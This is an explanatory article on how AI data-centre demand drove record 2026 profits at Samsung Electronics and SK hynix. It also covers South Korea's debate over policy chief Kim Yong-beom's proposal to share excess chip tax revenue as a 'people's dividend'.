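# Samsung and SK hynix's AI chip profits and South Korea's debate over a people's dividend

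## The two chipmakers, the policy chief and the proposal

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are South Korean companies that make memory chips, the parts of a computer that hold data. In the first quarter of 2026, as technology companies bought memory for AI data centres, the two earned a combined operating profit of about 95 trillion won (roughly $72 billion at the exchange rate of early December 2026). Each company's profit was a record. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, investment gains and tax.

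On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, then policy chief to President Lee Jae Myung, wrote on Facebook that part of the gains from AI infrastructure should be "structurally returned to all citizens", as translated in Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026). He provisionally called the idea *gukmin baedanggeum*, or "people's dividend". English-language newspapers also translate the term as "national dividend" or "citizen dividend".

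The people's dividend would come from the government, out of tax receipts, unlike an ordinary dividend, which a company pays to its shareholders out of profit. It need not be cash, and The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom's "AI National Dividend" the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* lists his suggested uses, which ranged from paying down national debt to accounts for retraining workers. The presidential office disowned the post as a personal opinion once the controversy spread. On 30 November Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling Democratic Party of Korea, revived the idea by proposing a "K-Bonus" for citizens, paid from the same kind of tax receipts.

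### Memory chips in an AI data centre

Memory chips store data for the processors that do a computer's calculations, and they come in two main kinds. DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower and cheaper for the same capacity, and it keeps its contents without power, so data centres use it for long-term storage.

AI puts an unusual load on working memory. A language model consists largely of billions of stored numbers, called weights, which the processor has to fetch from memory for each new piece of text. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and is answering a single user. The processor must then read about 100 gigabytes for every new word. If the memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second, the system can produce at most five words a second, however fast the processor calculates. Memory ten times as fast would raise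 the limit to fifty. Operators ease this limit by answering many users with each pass through the weights, and many models need only some of their weights for any one word. Even so, memory speed often determines how much useful work an expensive processor does.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM that eases this bottleneck. Manufacturers stack eight or more DRAM chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and mount the stack beside the AI processor. The short distance allows a thousand or more parallel data connections, compared with 64 on a standard memory module. HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM and sells for more. AI data centres also need ordinary DRAM for the general-purpose processors that manage the work, and NAND flash to store training data and saved copies of models.

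Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM and most of its DRAM. NAND flash has a few more large producers, including Kioxia of Japan. The three companies' customers include Nvidia, which designs AI processors, and data centre operators. Samsung also makes phones, televisions and other kinds of chips, so only part of its profit comes from memory. SK hynix sells little except memory. Because two of the three big suppliers are South Korean, the worldwide rush for memory chips became an issue for South Korea's public finances.

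### Kim Yong-beom and the policy chief's office

Kim Yong-beom is a career economic official. He entered the civil service through the 1986 examination, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Outline of Presidential Office Economic Team Emerges Three Days After Inauguration*, and spent much of the following decades on financial policy. Under President Moon Jae-in, he served as vice chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, and then as first vice minister of economy and finance. He also worked as a senior economist at the World Bank, according to Jang (2025) in *Top office appoints national policy director, newly established fiscal policy adviser*. Just before returning to government, he headed Hashed Open Research, the research arm of a blockchain investment firm, according to Bloomingbit's *President Lee Jae-myung Appoints Kim Yong-beom, CEO of Hashed Open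 Research*.

Lee appointed Kim on 6 June 2025, in the first days of the new administration. English-language reports give Kim's job several titles, including "presidential chief of staff for policy" and "director of national policy". It is a separate post from the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik. Kang announced the appointment and called Kim the "right person" to carry out Lee's promises on living standards, as The Korea Times' *Lee appoints veteran economic bureaucrat as presidential policy chief* (2025) reported.

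The policy chief coordinates economic and social policy across the government and designs the president's main projects, according to *김용범 靑 정책실장 사퇴…李, 하루 만에 사표 수리* (문, 2026), a report for the news site iNews24. Kim's brief covered economic, industrial and fiscal affairs, and he played a large part in tariff and investment negotiations with the United States. But he was an aide and could not impose a tax or spend public money himself. To do either, the government would have had to put a bill or a budget to the National Assembly.

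Investors traded shares on the strength of a Facebook post partly because Kim's posts had a track record. The Asia Business Daily described them as an advance channel, where a senior aide aired the government's thinking before any official announcement. A few days earlier, Kim had written there about the chip boom and the tax revenue it might bring. Readers could not reliably tell a personal reflection from an early signal of policy, and the presidential office drew that distinction only afterwards.

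Kim held the post for about 15 months. He offered his resignation on 31 August 2026, and Lee accepted it the next day. Yi (2026), in *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism on economic policies*, attributed his departure to two unpopular measures. The first was the introduction of single-stock leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply the daily gain or loss on one company's shares. The funds caused violent swings in the stock market and heavy losses for small investors. The second was a tax proposal that critics said unfairly penalised people who own only one home but live elsewhere. Hankyoreh's *Blue House policy chief resigns* (2026) also pointed to the backlash over the funds. Neither report gave the people's dividend as a reason, so there are no good grounds for saying that the proposal led to his resignation.

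The presidential office (the Blue House, or Cheong Wa Dae) played down the exit. One of its officials called it a change of personnel to keep policy moving. The official also said that presidential aides serve 14 to 18 months on average, according to 임 (2026), in *청와대, '김용범 책임론'에 선긋기…'교체 타이밍' 의구심*, an article for the news site Pressian. Yi's English report gives the average as "about six to 14 months". By either figure, 15 months was not a strikingly short term.

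The timing casts doubt on the official account. Lee reshuffled the cabinet on Sunday 30 August but kept Kim, and the opposition complained loudly. The next day, a Realmeter poll put Lee's approval rating at 38.9 percent, the first time it had dropped below 40, and Kim offered to resign. The political commentator Park Sang-byung told Yi that the president was in effect holding Kim accountable. But Kim may already have been on his way out, because on 29 August, before the reshuffle and the poll, he had posted an "autumn letter" on Facebook that 임 thought read like a farewell. In the letter he regretted not having looked more closely at how quickly and evenly the results of policy were reaching people's daily lives, and he named "K-shaped" growth, in which some people pull ahead while others fall behind, as an unsolved problem. The same concern was behind the people's dividend.

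The policy chief's post stood empty for a month. On 1 October Lee gave it to Ha Joon-kyung, an economist who had joined the presidential staff on the same day as Kim Yong-beom and had since run its economic growth portfolio (Yi, 2026, *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief*). When Kim Min-seok floated the K-Bonus on 30 November, the business daily Edaily's *또 김용범 국민배당금?* (이데일리, 2026) compared it to the people's dividend of the "former" policy chief.

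Another Kim Yong-beom was in the financial news that same week. *자본시장 개혁기구 출범⋯초대 위원장에 김용범 부회장* (윤, 2026) reported the Financial Services Commission's announcement on 26 November that Kim Yong-beom, vice chairman and chief executive of Meritz Financial Group, a private company, would chair a new committee on reforming the capital market. *Who is the chief behind Korea's capital market reform drive?* (Choi, 2026) traces his career from Korea Life Insurance and Samsung Securities to Meritz in 2011 and to the top of its holding company in 2014. He won a fifth consecutive term there in March 2026, while the other Kim Yong-beom was working for the president. The former policy chief, who proposed the people's dividend, has not returned to government through the committee, and the Meritz executive's views on shareholders' rights do not indicate what the former policy chief thinks.

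### Excess profit, excess tax revenue and a windfall tax

Much of the dispute over Kim's post was about a few similar-sounding terms, which a hypothetical company can illustrate. The company makes a profit of 10 trillion won in an ordinary year and 50 trillion in a boom year. The government drew up its budget before the full size of the boom was clear, and expected a profit of 20 trillion that year. Corporate tax in this example is a flat 25 percent of profit, with no deductions.

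| Term | Calculation | Trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| Excess profit | 50 earned, minus 10 in an ordinary year | 40 |
| Tax the company already owes | 25 percent of 50 | 12.5 |
| Excess tax revenue | 12.5 collected, minus the 5 in the budget | 7.5 |
| Windfall tax | a new tax, here 20 percent of the 40 of excess profit | 8 |

The company owes 12.5 trillion won in tax under existing law, and giving the 7.5 trillion won of excess tax revenue to citizens would not change that bill. A windfall tax, an additional tax on unusually high profits, would require the legislature's approval and raise the bill to 20.5 trillion won, leaving 8 trillion won less for shareholders.

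Excess profit and excess tax revenue also have different baselines. Excess profit depends on what counts as normal, which nobody in the South Korean debate has settled. If the normal level is 20 trillion instead of 10 trillion, the excess falls from 40 trillion to 30 trillion. Excess tax revenue depends on the government's forecast. If the government had correctly predicted a profit of 50 trillion, it would have budgeted for the full 12.5 trillion in tax and there would be no excess tax revenue, even though the company's profit would be the same. In practice, the figure also covers all government tax revenue, so a shortfall elsewhere can reduce it. If other taxes in the example came in 3 trillion under forecast, only 4.5 trillion of the excess would be left.

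The size of a people's dividend paid out of excess tax revenue thus depends partly on how much the finance ministry underestimated revenue. A government that wanted to share the boom every year would need another rule for deciding how much to set aside, because an accurate forecast would leave no excess to distribute.

Kim said he wanted to use excess tax revenue and was not proposing a windfall tax. His post was less clear, because it referred both to record "excess tax revenue" and to "structural excess profits" that the country should find a way to share. Financial News also mixed the two, first describing the plan as returning part of the chipmakers' excess profits to the public and then, in the next sentence, as redistributing some of the excess tax revenue those profits generate. Returning profits sounds like a new claim on the companies, whereas the tax revenue is money they would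 owe anyway.

### Timeline

- April 2026: Samsung Electronics and SK hynix report record operating profits for the first quarter, about 95 trillion won between them.
- 11 May 2026: Kim Yong-beom proposes a people's dividend in a late-evening Facebook post.
- 12 May 2026: The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, falls by as much as 5.1 percent during the day and closes about 2.3 percent down.
- Summer 2026: The government plans a Future Fund, which would put excess tax revenue from the chip boom into long-term public investment.
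- 1 September 2026: President Lee accepts Kim Yong-beom's resignation.
- 29 November 2026: The Bank of Korea, the central bank, issues an estimate of the additional value that the year's chip boom has generated.
- 30 November 2026: Kim Min-seok proposes the K-Bonus, a payment to citizens out of excess tax revenue.

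## How memory prices produced the record profits of early 2026

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix earned a combined 95 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because memory had become much more expensive. That was more than their combined operating profit for all of 2025, when Samsung made 43.6 trillion won (Money Today, 2026) and SK hynix made 47.2 trillion (StorageNewsletter, *SK hynix*, 2026).

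### From data-centre demand to higher prices

The boom began with customers who wanted more memory of every kind. Woo Hyun Kim, the chief financial officer of SK hynix, told investors on 23 April that demand was growing both for HBM and for the total amount of memory in server DRAM modules and solid-state drives, which are storage devices that use NAND flash (The Asia Business Daily, *SK hynix*). The company linked the wider demand to a shift towards "agentic" AI systems, which work through a task in many steps and run the model again at each one. These systems keep servers busy long after the model has been trained, and they need ordinary DRAM and storage as well as HBM (The Korea Times, 2026).

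Supply could not keep up, partly because HBM is made on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM. As Samsung, SK hynix and Micron moved capacity to HBM, they had less left for the memory in PCs and general-purpose servers. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) described this squeeze in January in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. HBM also needs more silicon per gigabyte, so switching a line to HBM removes more gigabytes of ordinary DRAM than it adds of HBM.

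SK hynix's finance chief said that a new factory takes several years to go from groundbreaking to full operation, and that the most important machines also have long delivery times. The company was expanding its M15X plant and preparing a large new site at Yongin, but neither could relieve the shortage in early 2026.

A shortage raises prices more when buyers can't easily do without the product. Suppose manufacturers can make 100 units of memory and customers want 110 at the old price. The price has to rise until customers give up 10 units. If many of them can wait a year, a small increase is enough. Data centre operators can't easily wait, because a server can't run without memory and an idle AI processor costs far more than the memory it lacks. Park Joon-deok, who leads DRAM marketing at SK hynix, said that "customers are prioritizing volume over price", according to The Investor's *Chipmaker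 smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*. Phone and PC makers, whose customers have tighter budgets, therefore did much of the cutting back.

As a result, contract prices rose nearly 83 percent from the previous quarter for some DRAM products and about 160 percent for some NAND products, according to *SK hynix Reports 5x 1Q26 Profit Surge* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce. SK hynix's own average prices rose less, by around 65 percent for DRAM and 75 percent for NAND. Those averages cover everything the company sold, including HBM, whose prices buyers and manufacturers usually settle well in advance.

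### The first-quarter results

Samsung (2026) reported revenue of 133.9 trillion won and operating profit of 57.2 trillion for January to March. A year earlier, the figures were about 79.1 trillion and 6.7 trillion. The chip division earned 53.7 trillion of the profit on revenue of 81.7 trillion, an operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) of 66 percent. Samsung's other businesses, including phones, televisions and displays, earned the remaining 3.5 trillion.

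SK hynix's revenue rose to 52.58 trillion won from about 17.64 trillion a year earlier, and its operating profit rose to 37.61 trillion won from about 7.44 trillion. Its operating margin was 72 percent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix forecasts prolonged chip supercycle* compared that with recent margins of 65 percent at Nvidia, whose AI processors use SK hynix's memory, and 58 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures those processors. SK hynix was earning a higher margin than Nvidia even though memory had long been a cheap, interchangeable part.

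Reports on these results mix up Samsung's overall growth with that of its chip division, and quarter-on-quarter growth with year-on-year growth.

| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue (trillion won) | Change on previous quarter | Change on year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, whole company | 133.9 | +43% | +69% |
| Samsung, chip division | 81.7 | +86% | +225% |
| SK hynix | 52.6 | +60% | +198% |

Samsung's chip sales rose 225 percent in the year to early 2026, according to *Samsung postQ snapshot* (Rupani, 2026). They had been about 25 trillion won in early 2025. The 86 percent rise, which is easy to mistake for yearly growth, is measured from the fourth quarter of 2025. The 69 percent rise in Samsung's total revenue understates the growth in chip sales because it includes phones and appliances, whose sales grew slowly.

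Profits grew faster than revenue at both companies. Samsung's company-wide operating profit rose 756 percent from a year earlier, to about 8.6 times its previous level, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics posts 66% semiconductor operating margin in Q1* (2026). SK hynix's profit rose 405 percent, to about five times its previous level.

### Why most of SK hynix's extra revenue became profit

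With hardly any other business to blur the figures, SK hynix is the better company for following the money from prices to profit.

| SK hynix (trillion won) | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.64 | 52.58 | +34.94 |
| Operating costs | 10.20 | 14.97 | +4.77 |
| Operating profit | 7.44 | 37.61 | +30.17 |

Revenue rose by 34.9 trillion won and operating profit by 30.2 trillion, so about 86 percent of the additional revenue became profit. (That this matches the quarterly growth in Samsung's chip sales is a coincidence.)

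A memory company's costs depend on what it makes and hardly at all on what customers pay. A chip takes the same silicon, electricity and machine time to make whether it sells for 5,000 won or 15,000. Based on the gross profit in Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), making the chips cost SK hynix about 10.9 trillion won in the quarter, while research, sales and administration cost about 4.1 trillion. Roughly 3.7 trillion of the total was depreciation and amortisation, mostly a share of what SK hynix had already spent on buildings and machines.

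If SK hynix had instead tripled its revenue by selling three times as many chips at the old price and the same cost per chip, its costs would have risen to about 30 trillion won and its profit to only 22 trillion. The margin would have stayed at its early 2025 level of 42 percent.

Comparing with the previous quarter is a stricter test, because price and shipment figures are available for that period and a company can add little capacity in three months. Revenue rose from 32.8 trillion won to 52.6 trillion, while costs rose from 13.7 trillion to 15.0 trillion. About 93 percent of the additional revenue became profit.

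By a rough calculation, higher average prices account for all of that increase in revenue. DRAM brought in 78 percent of first-quarter revenue, or about 41 trillion won, and NAND 21 percent, or about 11 trillion. At the previous quarter's average prices, the same shipments would have sold for about 25 trillion and 6.3 trillion won. Adding the small remainder of other sales gives 31.7 trillion, slightly less than SK hynix's actual revenue in the previous quarter. NAND revenue rose by more than half even though SK hynix shipped about 10 percent less NAND than in the previous quarter.

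Average prices can also rise because a company sells more of its expensive products, and SK hynix's finance chief credited both this shift and price increases. The calculation can't separate the two. The business also grew over the year, as its costs rose 47 percent, but growth in output can't explain most of the near tripling in revenue. TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) described the same pattern across the DRAM industry, with forecasts of revenue climbing because of prices alone while the cost of storing each bit kept falling.

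The arithmetic works just as quickly in reverse, which is why memory companies have gone from large profits to losses when prices fell.

### HBM, ordinary DRAM and NAND flash

By early 2026, Samsung and SK hynix made most of their money from ordinary memory, though people often describe the boom as an HBM boom. That description was fair for SK hynix in 2025, when its HBM sales more than doubled and lifted its results more than any other product did.

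Rupani breaks down the proportions for Samsung's first quarter, and Ansari and Kyal (2026) do the same for SK hynix's second quarter in *SK Hynix postQ*. Both analyses rely on Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that collects company figures and analysts' forecasts.

| Memory revenue (trillion won) | Samsung, first quarter | SK hynix, second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3.3 (4%) | 9.4 (12%) |
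| Ordinary DRAM | 48.8 (65%) | 48.9 (62%) |
| NAND flash | 22.7 (30%) | 21.0 (26%) |

Profit is harder to divide by product, because Samsung does not publish an operating profit even for its memory business as a whole, as 정 pointed out in *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'* (2026). But the revenue figures set an upper limit on HBM's share. If HBM had cost Samsung nothing to make, its 3.3 trillion won of sales would have been only 6 percent of the chip division's profit. The same assumption gives HBM about 16 percent of SK hynix's second-quarter operating profit. If HBM instead earned SK hynix's average margin, it contributed about 12 percent of that profit, ordinary DRAM about 62 percent and NAND about 26 percent.

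Even 12 percent may be too high, because ordinary DRAM had become the more profitable product. Samsung confirmed this on its 30 April earnings call, according to Digital Today. By June, a wafer of ordinary DRAM was bringing in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to *General-Purpose DRAM Surpasses HBM Margin Rates* (Kim, 2026), published in Edaily. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.) PC memory had become ten times as expensive within a year. HBM prices moved more slowly because so many HBM sales were under agreements made before the worst of the shortage.

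HBM's share of sales understates its part in the boom. Every production line that a manufacturer switched to HBM made ordinary DRAM scarcer, which raised the price of products that don't use HBM. The companies' results can't be used to work out how much of the increase came from this shortage and how much from data centres buying ordinary memory directly. Both causes trace back to AI, but buyers outside the AI business, such as companies buying office PCs, also paid the higher prices and so contributed to the chipmakers' record profits.

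### Samsung's weak HBM sales and its phone division

The small role of HBM explains how Samsung could do so well in a quarter when its HBM revenue came in 8.6 percent below analysts' forecasts. DRAM revenue as a whole beat forecasts by 10.1 percent, and NAND revenue beat them by 12.5 percent. Falling behind SK hynix in HBM, the industry's most prized product, would normally have hurt Samsung badly, but in early 2026 it may even have helped, because making less HBM left more capacity for the DRAM whose price was rising fastest. TrendForce had already cited an assessment by the news site ZDNet that SK hynix's heavier reliance on HBM was limiting its gains from the price surge at the end of 2025.

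Samsung was also recovering in HBM. In the first quarter it began selling HBM4, the newest generation, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. In the summer its managers expected HBM4 sales to triple from the second quarter to the third, according to Kyal (2026).

Higher memory prices hurt other parts of Samsung. The Galaxy S26 was a hit, and the phone business's revenue rose 3.6 percent on the year to 37.5 trillion won. But The Asia Business Daily's *Chipflation Impact* (2026) reported that its operating profit fell 35 percent, from 4.3 trillion won to 2.8 trillion, because the memory in each phone cost so much more. (The profit figure includes Samsung's small network equipment business.) Higher memory prices also hurt Samsung's display business and Harman, its audio and car electronics subsidiary.

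Samsung as a whole gained from higher memory prices. Its phone profits fell by 1.5 trillion won, but its chip division alone earned eight times what the entire company had earned a year before. Phone makers that don't produce memory faced higher costs with no memory profits to offset them.

Conditions for the phone business worsened during the year. Samsung's phone and network business lost 0.7 trillion won in the second quarter (Samsung, 2026) and another 0.6 trillion in the third (Baburajan, 2026, *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*). The third-quarter loss came despite new folding phones and higher sales than in the second quarter.

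### The second and third quarters

Both companies broke their own records twice more by October. Amounts in the table are in trillions of won. Samsung's entries for the end of 2025 are the rounded estimates that Samsung (2026) published in January.

| Quarter | Samsung revenue | Samsung operating profit | Samsung chip division's profit | SK hynix revenue | SK hynix operating profit | SK hynix margin |
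|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | about 93 | about 20 | – | 32.8 | 19.2 | 58% |
| Q1 2026 | 133.9 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 37.6 | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | 171.5 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 76% |
| Q3 2026 | 195.3 | 107.4 | 106.5 | 104.6 | 83.3 | 80% |

Together the two companies earned about 150 trillion won in the second quarter and 191 trillion in the third. This brought their profit for the first nine months to roughly 436 trillion won, nearly five times their combined profit for all of 2025. When Kim Yong-beom wrote his post in May, he had seen only the first-quarter figure of 95 trillion won.

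Samsung's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was 89.5 trillion won, 1,814 percent higher than a year earlier. The increase is so large partly because the profit in the second quarter of 2025 was only about 4.7 trillion won. Samsung's profit was also higher than Nvidia's between February and April, which was roughly 82 trillion won by Money Today's conversion. It would have passed 100 trillion won had Samsung not set aside a large sum for employee bonuses, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Posts 89.4 Trillion Won in Operating Profit, Surpassing NVIDIA* (2026).

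Most of the revenue growth still came from higher prices. In July, S&P Global (2026) published forecasts that average selling prices would be 212 percent higher than a year earlier for DRAM and 295 percent higher for NAND. SK hynix's second-quarter revenue rose 240 percent from a year earlier for DRAM and 344 percent for NAND. If its prices rose about as much as forecast, the company shipped only about 9 percent more DRAM and 12 percent more NAND.

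By the third quarter, SK hynix kept 80 won of every 100 won of sales as operating profit. Its revenue rose 328 percent from a year earlier and its operating profit rose 632 percent, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. About 90 percent of the revenue it added between the second and third quarters became profit.

Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was 107.4 trillion won, up from the 12.2 trillion that Samsung (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. HBM contributed more than it had in the spring, as sales of HBM4 grew strongly. But 정 cautioned that HBM4 alone could not explain the improvement, because memory prices had risen for every use, beginning with servers, and demand for server storage had also grown. Samsung's memory revenue growth still slowed, from more than 60 percent between the first and second quarters to 16 percent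 between the second and third.

Samsung, the maker of the world's best-selling phones, had also come to depend on chips for almost all its profit, much like SK hynix. Chips accounted for 94 percent of its operating profit in the first quarter and 99 percent in the third, when all its other businesses together contributed less than 1 trillion won.

### Why SK hynix's net profit exceeded its operating profit

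Net profit can also mislead. It is operating profit adjusted for interest, gains or losses on investments and currencies, and tax. It is normally lower than operating profit, mainly because of tax. In the third quarter, for example, Samsung reported an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won and a net profit of 75.1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

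SK hynix's first-quarter net profit of 40.3 trillion won was higher than its operating profit of 37.6 trillion because the company gained a net 14 trillion outside its business, including from investments and exchange rates. That brought its profit before tax to about 51.6 trillion, of which around 11 trillion went to tax.

In the second quarter, SK hynix reported a net profit of 93.9 trillion won, more than its entire revenue of 79.3 trillion won. Chip sales alone cannot produce a profit larger than revenue, and Ansari and Kyal pointed to favourable items outside the business. SK hynix holds an investment in its NAND flash rival Kioxia, and in October it declared a special dividend to share the gains from that investment with shareholders.

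SK hynix's net profit fell by 58 percent in the third quarter, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*. SK hynix (2026) reported a net profit of 39.8 trillion won, less than half of its operating profit. If tax took about the same share as in the first quarter, the company must have lost about 32 trillion won on non-operating items. Net profit alone is therefore a misleading guide to how the business performed that quarter, because operating profit rose by 38 percent.

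The swings largely cancelled out over the three quarters. Net profit for SK hynix's shareholders was 173.7 trillion won (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*), compared with operating profit of 181.4 trillion won.

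## Kim Yong-beom's argument, step by step

Kim Yong-beom made the case for a people's dividend in two long Facebook posts. On 8 May 2026, he argued that official statistics and tax forecasts were not keeping up with the chip boom. On 11 May, he explained why the boom might last and who should benefit from it.

### The post of 8 May: growth figures and tax forecasts

In the first post, titled "KOSPI 7500, and at the threshold of 10,000", Kim pointed to a mismatch between South Korea's exports and its official growth. Exports in April were 48 percent higher than a year earlier, and chip exports were more than 173 percent higher, yet official growth for the first quarter was only 1.7 percent.

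That 1.7 percent is growth in real GDP, which measures how much an economy produces, excluding price changes. If a country makes 100 chips at 10,000 won each one year and 100 at 20,000 won each the next, its real GDP doesn't change, because it made the same number of chips. But its nominal GDP, which values output at current prices, doubles. If the chipmaker's costs stay the same, its profit more than doubles, and so does the tax it owes. Early 2026 was close to this extreme, since higher prices brought in most of SK hynix's extra revenue.

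Kim also thought that statisticians were struggling to measure the chips. HBM improves in performance, density and power efficiency at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of a price rise reflects a better product (which real GDP should count as extra output) and how much is simply a higher price. He said the statistical system suited an economy whose output was counted in cars and refrigerators. He added that tax revenue in 2026 and 2027 could reach historic levels, and that the government should therefore stop basing fiscal policy on past averages.

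Korea Economic Daily's *Korea Chip Boom May Be Understated in GDP* judged his criticism only partly right. The government bases its revenue estimates on nominal GDP, which clearly showed the boom. Kim himself later cited year-on-year nominal growth of 17.1 percent for the first quarter. A Bank of Korea official also told the newspaper that the central bank had already counted HBM as a new product in its first-quarter estimate. Low real growth was therefore poor evidence that the tax forecasts were too low. They may well have been too low simply because few people had foreseen how far memory prices would rise.

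Even so, the post made a connection the dividend needed, between the chipmakers' record results and public money. Those results belonged to the companies, but Kim now told readers that a large sum would soon reach the treasury as well.

### The post of 11 May in seven steps

Kim published the second post close to midnight, which is why some newspapers date it 12 May. Its title was "A Nation on a Different Level: Korea's Long-Term Strategy in the AI Era". He did not number his steps, but the long translated quotations in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026) and Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) allow the following reconstruction:

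1. AI is a new kind of industrial infrastructure, and not only a software industry.
2. Each new use of AI adds to the demand for memory instead of replacing earlier demand.
3. Few companies and few countries can supply this infrastructure, and South Korea is one of them.
4. South Korea may therefore earn excess profits for a long time.
5. Such profits are concentrated by nature, and go mostly to people who already have access to productive assets.
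6. The gains rest on an industrial base that the whole nation built over half a century.
7. Part of the gains should therefore return to all citizens.

The first step matters because building AI infrastructure means buying chips, power equipment and machinery, and South Korea makes all three. If AI were purely a software business, most of the gains would go to the companies that write the software, and the best known of those are American.

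Kim's second step was a short history of demand. The first wave of AI investment went mainly into data centres for training models. Demand then spread to inference (running finished models for users), AI agents, "sovereign AI" (systems that a country keeps under its own control), and robots and other machines that AI operates. Each layer needs more memory than in the past, he wrote, and demand "accumulates in a nonlinear fashion" as layers are added. He also expected customers to keep upgrading. This was his answer to the objection that earlier memory booms ended when customers had bought enough.

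In his third step, Kim argued that the United States leads in design and platforms but has a limited manufacturing base, while China has enormous factories but faces problems of geopolitical trust. South Korea, he said, combines memory chips with batteries, displays, precision manufacturing, power equipment and industrial automation. The first-quarter results support his argument on memory but provide little support for the rest of the list. Higher memory prices hurt Samsung's display business, for example.

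Kim was more careful about lasting profits than his tone suggests. He said that if the changes in demand were structural, South Korea could for the first time earn excess profits over a sustained period. He called this a "technology monopoly economy", as opposed to the country's existing cyclical export economy. ("Monopoly" is loose, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron compete with one another.) One quarter of record profits was not enough evidence to determine which kind of economy South Korea would have. Kim closed by warning that the wrong choices could turn the country back into an ordinary cyclical exporter.

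### Concentration among countries and within South Korea

Kim relied on two kinds of concentration. One is among countries, because the world depends on a handful of places for AI hardware. Kim considered this an advantage for South Korea and described the country's manufacturing capability as close to "geopolitical leverage". This is why he expected the profits to be large and lasting.

The other is within South Korea, and he considered it a danger. He predicted that three groups were likely to gain a great deal through the market: shareholders in the memory companies, key engineers, and people who own assets in the Seoul area. He thought much of the middle class might get only indirect benefits, such as more purchasing power from a stronger won, limited government transfers and modest gains on what they owned.

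Two weeks later, Kim was defending high interest rates, high inflation and a *weak* won as "the cost of success", according to Financial News' *Chief Presidential Secretary for Policy Kim Yong-beom Says High Interest Rates* (2026). A weak won makes imports more expensive, so even the extra purchasing power he had predicted for the middle class now looked doubtful.

Profits can be concentrated in a few countries without being concentrated among a few people in each. If every South Korean owned the same number of Samsung and SK hynix shares, the world would depend just as heavily on South Korean memory chips, but the profits would be spread evenly across the population. So Kim overstated his case when he wrote that excess profits are concentrated "by nature". How widely they spread depends on who owns the shares, how the companies pay their staff and what the government taxes. His more modest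 claim that a richer country does not automatically share its wealth more widely is easier to defend.

### Sharing profits or spending tax revenue

Opposition politicians took "part of the gains" to mean part of the companies' profits. Kim gave them some grounds for this by mixing profit terms with tax terms, as Korea Economic Daily's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue* pointed out. The passage where he named the proposal supports their reading most, because on its own it sounds like a claim on profits. He asked how to "institutionalize structural excess profits for society" and offered "people's dividend" as a provisional name for that principle.

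Other passages concern money that the treasury would already have. Kim wrote that if a structural boom led to record excess tax revenue, how to use it was a "design issue" that the country should naturally consider. He added that without excess tax revenue, the people's dividend is an empty idea. (English translations have "hollow", "a fantasy" and "a pipe dream".) This condition would be odd for someone who wanted a levy on profits, because a levy could raise money even if tax revenue did not exceed the budget forecast. The Asia Business Daily noted that his options included paying down the national debt and building up a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), which are things a finance ministry does with revenue it already has.

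The two sets of terms are consistent if excess profits are the reason citizens have a claim and excess tax revenue is the money that would pay it. This is the most plausible reading of the post, and it matches Kim's later statement that he was not proposing a windfall tax. It also weakens an objection from Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the opposition People Power Party, who asked what standard would separate excess profits from normal ones. A plan to spend excess tax revenue would not need that standard, because the excess can be measured against the budget forecast.

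But the forecast is a strange basis for a moral claim. If half a century of collective effort entitles citizens to part of the chip profits, the amount should presumably depend on the profits or the effort, not on an error in the budget. In his 8 May post, Kim also called for an overhaul of the forecasting system, which would leave no excess to pay out if it worked.

On 13 May, President Lee wrote that Kim had been talking about excess tax revenue and that reports to the contrary were "malicious fake news", according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Chung Un-chan, a former prime minister, also understood the proposal as a plan for tax revenue. In *The truth about profit-sharing*, he complained that some of the media had improperly brought the separate idea of profit-sharing into the debate.

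Nevertheless, the government continued to speak of profits. On 10 June a British economic publication released remarks in which Lee called for a new mechanism, like a basic income, to return part of the "excess profits" to the public, as 한 (2026) reported in *李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요"*. On 26 June Kim again conflated tax revenue with profits. He said that the whole public should benefit from the coming "enormous tax revenues", and then called for a programme that "recirculates the semiconductor profits", according to Seo (2026), in *Kim Yong-beom*. By then both men knew how such language would sound, so it is hard to blame all the confusion on hostile editing.

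### The suggested uses and the example of Norway

Kim left open what the dividend would be. "The key is not individual programs but the principle itself," he wrote. He then listed some possibilities:

- start-up capital for young people
- a basic income for farming and fishing communities
- support for artists
- better pensions for older people
- education accounts to help people retrain for an economy with AI

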